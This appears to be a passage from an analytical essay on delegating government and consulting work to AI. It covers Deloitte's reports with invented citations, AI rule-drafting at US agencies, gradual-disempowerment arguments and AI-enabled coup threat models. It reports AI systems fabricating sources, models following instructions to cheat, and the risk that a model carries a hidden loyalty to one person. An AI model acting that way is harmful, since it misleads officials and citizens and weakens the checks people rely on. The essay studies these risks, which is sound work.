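Deloitte disclosed its use of GPT-4o only in the revised version, which the department published in October 2025. The disclosure described the code-analysis tool, which the department had already approved. In its letter, Deloitte links the false citations to later work on the text, for which it had used AI without the department's knowledge. Rudge, however, read the disclosure as a confession that AI had done the "core analysis" and caused the errors. In a letter that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) also released, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw complained that Deloitte had never told the department that AI caused the errors.

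### Whether the findings were unaffected

Deloitte said throughout that the errors had not affected its findings. On 22 August, the day a journalist first asked about them, it told the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the invented quotation, which was in the main text. Deloitte then had the whole report checked under its chief risk officer and rewrote its account of the case, but again said that no finding or recommendation had changed.

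The department agreed publicly that the substance of the analysis remained valid, although Rishniw had written privately that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of it. Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations based on such a flawed method.

Deloitte has a good case for its main findings. Both versions of the report describe poor documentation, undetected defects in the IT system and a punitive approach that made the effects of errors worse. The consultants could draw on interviews, departmental documents and the system's code, and citing a non-existent law book does not affect whether the software has a defect. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government, separately found that the department had unlawfully cancelled some people's payments, so there is evidence against the system apart from Deloitte's report.

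Deloitte's corrections are less reassuring. It proposed to replace six citations to various pages of a nonexistent book attributed to Crawford with one real chapter she co-wrote. It replaced an invented article about lessons from the social security system with a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office. If an article on a different subject can replace a reference without changing the argument, the argument can't have depended on that reference. Rudge said Deloitte had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it.

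Deloitte's claim is probably true of its findings about the software, partly because the false references did little to support them. The claim is harder to accept for the legal and policy reasoning, where a reader would expect the references to matter. AI could have damaged the findings most through the code analysis, and correcting footnotes doesn't test whether it did. The department could check by having engineers examine a sample of the code themselves.

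Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587, or about 22 per cent of the total. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Department of Finance told a Senate hearing that it had learned of the errors from the press. On 14 October the firm's chief executive apologised, and Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Six weeks earlier it had told the government that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its policies. Whether they did matters to other clients, because Deloitte needs to enforce its rules if staff skipped the review, but needs better rules if they carried it out and failed to notice that a book did not exist.

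### A health staffing plan in Canada

Deloitte's report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador raises a more serious doubt about findings. The province paid nearly C$1.6 million for the 526-page report, published in May 2025, which advised on virtual care, incentives to keep staff and other responses to a shortage of nurses and doctors. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, writes that a local news outlet, the Independent, found citations to made-up papers, some of them supporting conclusions about cost-effectiveness. The report also credited real researchers with papers they hadn't written. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, was listed as an author of one such paper with six others, only three of whom she had worked with.

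Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and said it had not used AI to write the report, only "to support a small number of research citations". But a paper showing that a policy is worth its cost is evidence for adopting it. If the paper does not exist, correcting the citation is not enough, and Deloitte needs to show what else supports the conclusion. The plan may still be sound, since other research might support it, but the province can't know until someone redoes those parts of the analysis.

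### The firms' own marketing

AI errors have also been found in reports by the other members of the Big Four, but the KPMG and PwC reports were the firms' own publications, not advice bought by a government. KPMG published *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI* in October 2025 and withdrew it the following June. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all told the Financial Times that KPMG's descriptions of their AI use were wrong. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, attributed the errors to hallucination.

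In July 2026 the Financial Times, again working with GPTZero, found fake footnotes and made-up sources in four PwC reports about AI and electric vehicles in the Middle East. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) notes that one report cited a PwC survey of chief executives, but its footnote led to a news article that never mentioned the survey. The web address in another footnote still contained a ChatGPT tag. Constantin also names EY among the firms caught.

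| Firm | Document | Who paid for it | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | Review of automated benefit penalties | Australian government | Invented references and an invented court quotation |
| Deloitte Canada | Health staffing plan | Newfoundland and Labrador | Invented papers, some supporting conclusions about cost |
| KPMG | Report on AI agents | KPMG | Descriptions of AI use that the organisations concerned disputed |
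| PwC | Four reports on AI and electric vehicles | PwC | Fake footnotes, made-up sources and misattributed claims |

No client relies on a firm's marketing for a particular decision, so these errors do less direct harm. They are also weak evidence of how carefully KPMG or PwC treats paid work, which may go through stricter checks. But an official looking for evidence about AI in hospitals could easily have quoted KPMG's account of the health service, and a model writing a later briefing could have used it too.

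Outsiders exposed the errors in all four cases in the table. Rudge knew Crawford's field, and UBS knew how it used AI. The others were journalists and the detection company GPTZero. Invented sources are among the easiest AI errors to prove, because anyone can search for the cited work. A draft that cites real studies but ignores better ones would pass that search, so the known cases probably under-represent this kind of omission, which matters most for policy.

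### Why checking loses out

A client can see how long a report is, how well it is written and when it arrives, but not how many hours the consultants spent reading. Governments often hire consultants for expertise their own staff lack, so they are poor judges of the result. Economists call such services "credence goods", because the buyer must take their quality largely on trust even after paying.

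The way consultancies usually charge encourages them to draft with AI. Under a fixed price, each hour a consultant saves by using AI adds to the firm's profit. Under hourly billing, the firm earns less when it works faster, but a rival that drafts with AI can quote a lower price, so the firm faces much the same pressure to use it.

Checking that references exist is fairly cheap. The department lists 141 footnotes in the Australian report. If each took ten minutes to check and a junior consultant's time cost A$300 an hour (both invented figures), the check would cost about A$7,000, less than 2 per cent of the fee. A firm that stood to lose only its last instalment would save money by skipping the check if it put the chance of exposure below about 7 per cent. But a firm like Deloitte also risks losing much more in future work. It had won almost A$25 million of work from this one department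 since 2021. If exposure cost it A$5 million in future contracts, the check would be worth doing even if the chance of exposure were only 1 in 700.

So the interests of the firm's staff explain the failure to check better than the firm's interests do. A consultant with a report due on Friday gets the whole benefit of finishing on time, while the partners and shareholders suffer most of the damage from a scandal. Deloitte had already trained the team to review all AI output against the source material.

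Checking the reasoning takes far longer than checking the references because the reviewer has to read the original evidence, as with the asylum summaries. An organisation can now produce a draft in an hour that would take a week to check properly, and few clients pay for that week. The firms may not know how much quality they are losing. In June 2025, Britain's accounting regulator warned that the Big Four were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

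### From the model to the minister

Several people usually handle a consultant's AI draft before it becomes policy. The consultant edits it, a partner signs it, an official reads it and writes a summary for the minister, and the minister decides. These steps work as safeguards only if each person checks the draft as though nobody else had.

If three people review a draft and each independently catches 60 per cent of its errors, about 6 per cent of the errors remain. If each assumes the others have been careful and catches only 20 per cent, about half remain. The second case may be closer to what happens when a famous firm delivers a polished report to a busy department.

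The Australian department looked at the footnotes before it accepted the report. On 1 July 2025 one of its staff sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues", nine of them about broken links. The plan gave Deloitte one day to fix such problems before delivery on 4 July. Most of the invented works had no links, so the formatting check missed them. The department could have checked each reference in July, but it had paid Deloitte to provide that assurance. After the scandal began, it checked the references one by one and queried more than 40 entries in the final report. Some had only a minor fault such as a wrong year, while for others the staff could not find the source at all.

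Disclosure rules, discussed later with other legal duties, would help the people who handle a document after it is drafted. An official who knows that a chatbot completed the citations has more reason to look them up than one who thinks a lawyer did.

### Drafting US transport rules with Gemini

Officials can use AI to draft rules themselves instead of hiring consultants. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its version of Google's Gemini. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains, among other things. More than 100 staff had attended a demonstration in December. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing a regulation. According to a staff member briefed on the matter, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that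 it had not yet published.

The administration's main argument for drafting rules with AI is speed. Writing a federal regulation takes months and sometimes years, and delay can do harm, for instance when an outdated rule keeps safer equipment off the market. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He told colleagues that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. Notes of the meeting also record him as saying that the department wanted "good enough" and didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one.

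That standard may be sensible for a routine amendment, but it is a poor one for deciding how often an airline must inspect an engine part. Zerzan does not seem to have distinguished between the two cases. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules and warned that people would get hurt.

The presenter asked the audience for a topic and had Gemini write a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule and its reasons. One employee recalled that the result looked right but seemed to lack the text that would become law. Another recalled the presenter calling most of what goes into the preambles of such documents "word salad". Preambles contain a lot of boilerplate, but agencies also use them to explain why they chose one rule over another, so a model that fills in the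 preamble may be supplying reasons for a decision that nobody has yet thought through.

The presenter said staff would correct any hallucinations, which one employee took to mean that their job would be "to proofread this machine product". The department now has fewer people to do that, after a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025. More than 100 of those who left were lawyers.

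Scholars who study government AI had mixed views, and some thought Gemini could be a useful research assistant under close supervision. Bridget Dooling, who teaches administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, objects that officials hope to outsource work that legal and policy experts usually do. It is also unclear how widely the plan has spread. The department called itself the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

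### A tool for deleting regulations

In 2025 DOGE, the cost-cutting team behind the list of veterans' contracts, offered agencies an AI tool for removing regulations. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* summarises a Washington Post report that the tool would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and that DOGE expected about 100,000 of them could be deleted. According to the report, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks.

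The instructions to HUD's reviewers have since become public. According to HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), it worked as follows:

1. The tool analysed each section of a regulation and recorded in a spreadsheet whether the law required it. It also marked individual clauses for deletion in sections that would stay.
2. A policy official chose "agree", "disagree" or "exclude" for each section. Excluding a section took it out of the exercise, for example because another rule change already covered it.
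3. Lawyers could review the choices. The software then drafted the documents needed to repeal or amend the rules.
4. After the public had commented, the software would sort the comments into groups of arguments, and officials would pick the ones they considered substantive. It would then draft the final rule.

According to the slides, agency staff would "make all the decisions", but the instructions made the proposed deletions "the default case". An official who agreed with a deletion only had to select one word, while one who wanted to keep the section had to justify it in about three or four sentences. Deleting a section the tool would have kept required only about one sentence of justification.

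Suppose the tool marks 500 sections for deletion, and an official needs one minute to agree to a deletion but 15 minutes to write a justification for keeping a section. Agreeing to every deletion would take about 8 hours, while justifying every section would take about 125. Even a conscientious official with a week to spare would have to accept most of the deletions. As with the veterans' contracts, the tool officially only recommends, but the extra work of disagreeing moves it towards the fourth step of the ladder of delegation.

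The model also had to make judgements that belong to elected politicians or their appointees. Its criteria included whether a rule had a basis in statute, whether its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits, and whether it harmed the national interest by impeding innovation. People disagree about the last two because they want different outcomes, and a more accurate model would not settle that disagreement. According to The Daily Beast, a HUD employee told the Washington Post that the tool had made several errors, including wrongly flagging the wording of rules as going beyond the statute. HUD replied that the tool was meant to add to its staff's judgement, not replace it.

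The best argument for the tool is that agencies rarely have time to reread their old rules, and some of those rules are obsolete. DOGE claimed that it would cut the time by 93 per cent and free lawyers for more valuable work. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a former Labor Department employee who called DOGE's assumptions about the review of public comments "wildly incorrect", because that work often takes weeks and DOGE had allowed hours. If people take longer than DOGE thought, AI might save even more time than DOGE claimed, but the mistake also suggests that the designers didn't know what the work involves.

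The documents show how DOGE wanted HUD to use the tool, but not whether HUD repealed any regulations because of it. One person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the official register of federal rules could settle the question, and HUD's published list of AI uses omits the tool. Other departments have similar tools. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents for rescinding them, and argues that agencies will probably keep using language models for rulemaking after this administration leaves office.

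### Reasons that an agency can defend in court

US courts can strike down a regulation if the agency did not reason properly in making it. Judges look for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision, says Lauren McFerran, who heads a technology institute at the trade union federation AFL-CIO, in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (July 2026). She argues that an advanced AI system is a "black box", so a court may be unable to tell how the agency got from the evidence to its decision. Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that former federal officials also warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI.

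The black-box objection is weaker if the model only helps with drafting, because courts mostly judge the explanation an agency publishes and seldom examine an official's private reasoning either. A rule with clear reasons, real evidence and proper answers to its critics might well survive a legal challenge even if a model helped draft it. The greater danger is that the published reasons are bad. If a model misreads a statute or cites a nonexistent study and nobody at the agency notices, the rule's opponents have a strong incentive to find the mistake. Regulations are better protected than consultants' reports in this respect, because an industry that stands to lose millions will pay lawyers to check the sources. But a repeal that harms tenants who can't afford lawyers may get much less scrutiny.

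The objection becomes stronger when the model chooses which rules to repeal or which evidence counts. The official reasons may then be a plausible story written after the fact, and the agency itself may be unable to explain the choice. A contributor to the Yale administrative law blog Notice & Comment adds that when agencies buy AI as an ordinary commercial product, federal purchasing rules give them little power to make the vendor disclose how it trained the model. The contributor concludes that agencies generally cannot buy a model this way, use it for rulemaking and still comply with the law on reasoned decisions. That conclusion seems too broad for a model that corrects grammar, but it is somewhat persuasive for one that weighs costs and benefits.

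In rulemaking, AI has been used longest on public comments. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. Software does this much faster and, in his view, rather effectively. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses a generative tool for such work. But an agency has to respond to significant objections, so whoever groups the comments influences which objections it answers. If 40,000 people send the same letter and one engineer points out that a valve will fail in cold weather, officials could miss the engineer's comment in a summary organised by volume.

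Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, fears that officials could also use AI to filter out comments deliberately. He points to the National Endowment for the Humanities, where DOGE staff asked ChatGPT in 2025 whether particular grants fell under the diversity programmes that the administration wanted to eliminate. They told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, about one sentence. This became known only through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants. No comparable evidence has emerged of an agency filtering comments in this way.

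### Leaders who consult chatbots

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, such as by asking what others had done or whether he should take the opposite view. His office said that he did not give the chatbots sensitive information. The AI researcher Virginia Dignum said that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT, and critics worried that he would come to trust the chatbots too much.

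Kristersson's account shows that he asked chatbots for opinions, but not that any answer changed a policy. Asking whether to think the opposite is a good use of a chatbot for someone whose staff may hesitate to disagree with him. A prime minister also has civil servants, party colleagues and an opposition to point out a bad idea, so he depends less on a chatbot than a caseworker with a queue of cases does.

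In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public procurement and said it would make government tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun that year as an assistant on the government's online services portal. The decree appointing the cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with him.

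Diella's best-known activities in the following months did not involve awarding contracts. It addressed parliament in a video, and in October Rama announced that it would have 83 "children", assistants that would take notes and offer advice to his party's members of parliament. In December, a court ordered house arrest for the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations don't show that anyone manipulated Diella, but they point to a weakness in Rama's promise, because officials who can't bribe a system may still be able to choose what information it receives.

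The questions about the United States concern much graver decisions, and less is known. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a letter about President Trump's use of AI that two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, sent him in late October 2026. They cited press reports that Trump had spent hours talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, during a meeting with Musk in December 2025. He had reportedly asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro.

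Even if the reports that the letter cites are accurate, they show only that Trump asked Grok. If Grok's answer had settled part of the decision for him, he would have delegated that part, but the reports don't establish that it did. Grok's critics particularly worry about who controls the model, since its maker had until recently worked for the president and had views of his own.

Raskin and Garcia also raised two military incidents as examples of AI misuse. One was a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children. The other was a near miss that they said could have started a war with China, in which US forces prepared to intercept a ship they had misidentified. In the letter, they presented the strike and the deaths as fact but AI's role only as a possibility, asking for the facts "if" the military had acted on a chatbot's faulty advice.

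The two asked for a closed briefing by 11 November and for the White House's rules on keeping records of the president's and his staff's exchanges with chatbots. They argue that these exchanges are presidential records, which by law belong to the public. The National Archives tells federal agencies to keep AI results they rely on to make decisions, but lets each agency judge when that applies. A transcript would show what a leader asked and whether the answer came before or after the decision.

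## Whether many small delegations could cost people control of institutions

An asylum office can stop using AI summaries, and a patient in Utah can still see a doctor, so no single delegation of this kind would make people lose control of a country. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could still lose their influence over governments, companies and other institutions step by step, as AI takes over people's part in running them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues set it out in a 2025 paper, and the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours summarises the paper in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*. People could lose influence this way even if every system did what its user asked, whereas many stories of AI catastrophe involve a system that deceives its makers or seizes power.

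The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, money and consent.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for much of that work.
3. Each replacement makes sense for whoever makes it, if only because competitors are doing the same.
4. Going back gets more expensive as skills and staff disappear.
5. People's influence therefore declines, perhaps permanently, although no system has sought power.

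80,000 Hours is very unsure how likely this is, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify more research.

### Why institutions serve people

A government that needs soldiers, taxpayers and clerks has to keep enough people willing to fight, pay and turn up for work. Workers can put pressure on an employer by striking because the employer needs their labour. If institutions could do without people, they would have less reason to treat people well.

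But rich democracies also support people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and severely disabled people. If their votes and legal rights are their main protection, replacing clerks with software might change little. However, rights depend on judges, police officers and clerks to enforce them, and AI could replace some of those people.

Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison. A government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers, and many such governments are autocratic, though political scientists disagree about how much oil contributes to this. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions may therefore outlast the dependence on taxpayers that helped to create them, at least if they are strong before it ends.

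*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on a discussion forum, questions whether institutions already serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes. Robodebt is a reason to doubt that they do, since Australia's government pursued unlawful debts for years while people still held the senior positions. 80,000 Hours accepts that institutions also produce wars and pollution, but replies that people have on the whole become richer and lived longer under them. If institutions serve people less well than the argument assumes, people have less influence to lose, but they are also less likely to notice losing it.

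### How quickly AI is taking over the work

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they compare it to electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it. Similarly, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

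Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as whether someone will reoffend. Most used statistical methods that are decades old. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that these are the most cautious adopters, while the boldest will set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and IT staff to install a prediction tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. Hours of use are also a poor measure of influence, because an official could get a whole set of tariff rates from a chatbot in one session. (The group suspects that this happened with the US tariffs of April 2025, which the government denied.)

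In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people can have access to a tool without using it for much. They note that doctors used AI to transcribe dictated notes, among other things, but only about 12 per cent of doctors used it for help with diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from 2023. They expect malpractice liability, professional codes and regulation to stop most doctors from handing their decisions to ChatGPT.

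Later figures partly support both sides. By 2026 the share of doctors in the AMA's survey who used AI for help with diagnosis had risen to only 17 per cent, but hundreds of thousands of clinicians were using OpenEvidence, often to ask about treatment. Formal authority has moved to AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but AI advice has spread much faster than electricity did, and real authority can move with that advice.

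The hypothesis is about a gradual process, so slow change would not refute it. Slow change would, however, give people more time to notice and respond.

### What would be left for people to do

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control because more and more of their work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, automatic cut-outs, limits on what a system can access, and actions that a person can undo. They don't want a person to approve every output, because they think the reviewer usually ends up approving outputs without checking them, or the system loses out to a less safe competitor that has no reviewer. For example, an auditor could find omissions in asylum summaries by comparing a sample with the transcripts, without slowing down every caseworker.

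This plan depends on people still having something to add. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. They accept that a human partner in chess can hardly do better than defer to the program, but they expect few real tasks to be like chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. By summer 2026 the ten best bots on Metaculus had matched ten professional forecasters, so the prediction may still hold, but barely. In most of the medical comparisons, doctors with AI did no better than AI alone.

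If that becomes common, supervisors will add little by correcting individual answers. People could still choose the goals, decide what counts as a mistake and switch a system off. A director can exercise these important powers without the hundred caseworkers who used to share in the decisions. According to the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. If the post is accurate, AI could be a "normal" technology and people could still delegate a great deal to it.

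Other critics accept that AI may spread slowly but doubt that people can control it with existing methods. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) calls for urgent technical progress on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

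### Sensible choices that add up badly

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets to limit delegation, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind.

But everyone can see a car crash, and the company's name is on the car. A wrongly refused benefit claim mostly hurts the claimant, who may not know why it was refused and can't take it to a competing agency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies neglect safety when other people bear the harm from accidents, but think regulation can stop this by making the companies pay for that harm. Their argument is therefore weaker for a government department, unless courts or auditors impose similar consequences for its mistakes.

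One organisation's shortcut can also weaken another's safeguards. A lawyer or tribunal judge who reads a whole asylum transcript protects the claimant from a caseworker who read only the summary. If all three start using summaries, each saves time but removes a check that the other two were relying on, and none of them records that loss. The third premise can hold through this kind of neglect alone, even if nobody acts foolishly or in bad faith.

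### Taking decisions back

Organisations have withdrawn automated systems quickly when they still had an alternative. In August 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set A-level grades because the pandemic had stopped the exams. The model lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades teachers had proposed. After protests, the government abandoned it within days and gave students whichever was higher, the teachers' grade or the model's. It could do this because schools had already submitted a full set of teachers' grades.

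In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. It reversed the decision the following month and apologised. Because it had announced the cuts so recently, it could still offer most of the affected staff their old jobs.

These cases suggest that organisations can reverse delegation early on. They don't show whether an organisation could still do so after five years, when experienced staff have left and their replacements have only ever worked with AI. In a hypothetical agency that once had 100 caseworkers, each experienced caseworker can train two recruits a year, who can train others the year after. If the agency kept 20 caseworkers, it could have 100 again within two years. If it kept 5, it would need three years. If it kept none, it would have to hire experienced people from elsewhere, which is easy if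 no other agency has automated and very hard if the others have too. Withdrawal could therefore look easy to each agency even if they couldn't all withdraw at once.

Staff turnover alone can quickly leave an organisation with few people who have done the work without AI. Home Office asylum decision-makers were leaving at a rate of 42 per cent a year in 2025. If that rate continued and applied equally to everyone, only about a third of those who had worked without the summarisation tool would remain two years after its rollout. The share could be higher, because the newest recruits tend to leave first.

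Withdrawing a tool may also fail to end the delegation, because staff can turn to unofficial ones, as some asylum caseworkers already have.

### Whether good AI advisers would protect people

AI could also give people more influence. A refused asylum claimant could ask an AI adviser to compare the transcript with the refusal letter and find a fact the caseworker missed. A member of parliament with two assistants could use one to question a 500-page bill that only the ministry's lawyers used to understand. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an adviser raises $E$ for people who were too busy or too poor to inform themselves. 80,000 Hours lists a broader version of this objection, that advanced AI will help people deal with disempowerment if they avoid its other dangers.

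The writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if AI is aligned with its user and its developer, because people would keep voluntarily giving it more power. He thinks humanity would be unlikely to survive long after losing power this way, which goes well beyond what his premises establish. But he is right that a loyal AI adviser would not necessarily prevent disempowerment. If a manager asks whether automating a department would save money, an honest adviser may correctly say yes. If competitors get the same answer, they will probably automate too.

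Advisers could help people agree on a rule that restrains everyone, but someone must still be able to enforce it. Workers whose employer no longer needs them might receive excellent advice and still have nothing to bargain with. They would have to rely on votes and courts, so advisers' ability to protect people depends largely on the first premise. Advisers are more clearly useful today, when many claimants and patients lack information.

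### The same mistake in many places

If many organisations use the same AI model, they can all make the same mistake, even if people remain in control of each one. In a 2021 mathematical study of "algorithmic monoculture", Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the method each organisation used before.

In an invented example, two hospitals each want to hire one doctor from the same three applicants, only one of whom is good. They choose in random order. Each hospital's own recruiter picks the good applicant 60 per cent of the time if she is still available. A ranking program puts her first 75 per cent of the time, second 5 per cent and last 20 per cent.

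If both hospitals rely on their recruiters, each has a 42 per cent chance of hiring the good applicant. If one switches to the program, its chance rises to 53 per cent and the other's falls to about 38. The second hospital then does better by switching too, which leaves each with a 40 per cent chance. Both have chosen sensibly, but they end up slightly worse off than when they relied on recruiters. The applicant's chance of getting either job also falls, from 84 to 80 per cent. When the program ranks her last, both hospitals miss her, whereas a second recruiter might have corrected the first one's mistake.

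The effect can be much larger for someone who needs only one organisation to say yes. If five banks each wrongly refuse 1 in 10 creditworthy borrowers for unrelated reasons, all five will refuse only 1 in 100,000 of these borrowers, compared with 1 in 10 if the banks all follow the same model.

Real systems fall between these extremes. Recruiters who had the same training share prejudices, and two banks may give the same model different instructions and data. To measure the risk, researchers would have to give many organisations the same cases and count how often they get the same ones wrong.

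### Options that a vendor's training rules out

Park used 20 business dilemmas in experiments on how vendors limit their models' advice. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Every dilemma had a cautious option that fitted the values vendors aim for and another that served the company's commercial interests.

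Each model answered 50 times under neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, which stressed shareholder returns, imminent bankruptcy or a threat from competitors. Park counted how often the pressure changed the model's usual answer.

| Model | Dilemmas where it usually chose the cautious option | How often pressure reversed that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
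| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

The two Llama versions show the effect of training most clearly, because they are otherwise the same model. Park had no untrained versions of GPT or Claude to compare. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, pressure reversed GPT's choice 78 per cent of the time and Claude's 11 per cent, so a company's choice of vendor could change the advice it gets.

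Many people would be glad that a model won't relax food safety to please shareholders, but the same rigidity could do harm when the unusual option is the right one. In Park's hypothetical example, the law requires a firm to allocate scarce medical resources on clinical criteria, but the firm's AI system cannot endorse this because its vendor trained it to avoid discrimination.

The experiments don't establish Park's conclusion that better prompts cannot solve the problem. The prompts were deliberately simple, whereas a customer could explain the legal position at length or supply documents. The models were also small. The results do show that a short description of the circumstances often fails to change the advice, and a busy manager may offer little more.

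The two Llama versions were asked to rank the interests at stake in business decisions. The version without alignment training put shareholders first in 69 per cent of answers and customers first in 8 per cent. After alignment training, those figures were 28 and 42 per cent. An organisation using either version would get advice that favoured some interests over others, without having chosen which.

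Park suggests that organisations may prefer to delegate their most contested decisions, because a system that rules out some options can end an argument between departments. Over time, organisations could lose the ability to settle such disputes themselves and come to depend more on the vendor. Park has no data on whether this happens. If it does, delegation would become harder to reverse, as the fourth premise predicts.

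### Leaders who no longer need their staff

Gradual disempowerment could leave nobody in charge, but automation could also give a few people far more power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that leaders have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. Obedient machines would not refuse a leader's orders, as people sometimes do. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, for example, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

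Officials can provide a less dramatic version of this check by refusing or exposing unlawful orders. Suppose 1 official in 100 would do so, and each decides independently. A scheme that needs 300 officials then has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one who objects. If software does most of the work and the scheme needs only 10 officials, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Real officials influence one another, and Robodebt shows that a large staff doesn't guarantee that anyone stops a bad policy. But a scheme is easier to keep going when fewer people must take part.

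Evidence on whether AI systems would refuse illegitimate orders is mixed. In Köbis and colleagues' die game, language models followed instructions to cheat far more often than people did. In Park's dilemmas, Claude almost never gave way to pressure. Such rigidity frustrates managers who have good reason to make an exception, but it could also obstruct a leader who gives an illegitimate order.

A model's refusals are a weaker safeguard than those of a large staff, though, because they depend on a few decisions by one vendor. If one copy of a model accepts an order, the others probably will too. A government could press the vendor to change the model, or retrain a freely downloadable one to refuse less. Davidson and colleagues also warn that someone could secretly build loyalty to a particular person into a model.

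### How anyone would notice

Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND, warns in its *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people might lose their ability to shape the future without a clear, dramatic moment when it happens. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) therefore propose ways to measure this loss. They look at "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a choice if they agree. A coalition is minimal if removing any one member would take away that power.

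On a grants board of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a decision, which makes ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of those ten groups consists entirely of people. If the two systems run on the same model and always vote alike, the three remaining people can outvote them only if all three agree.

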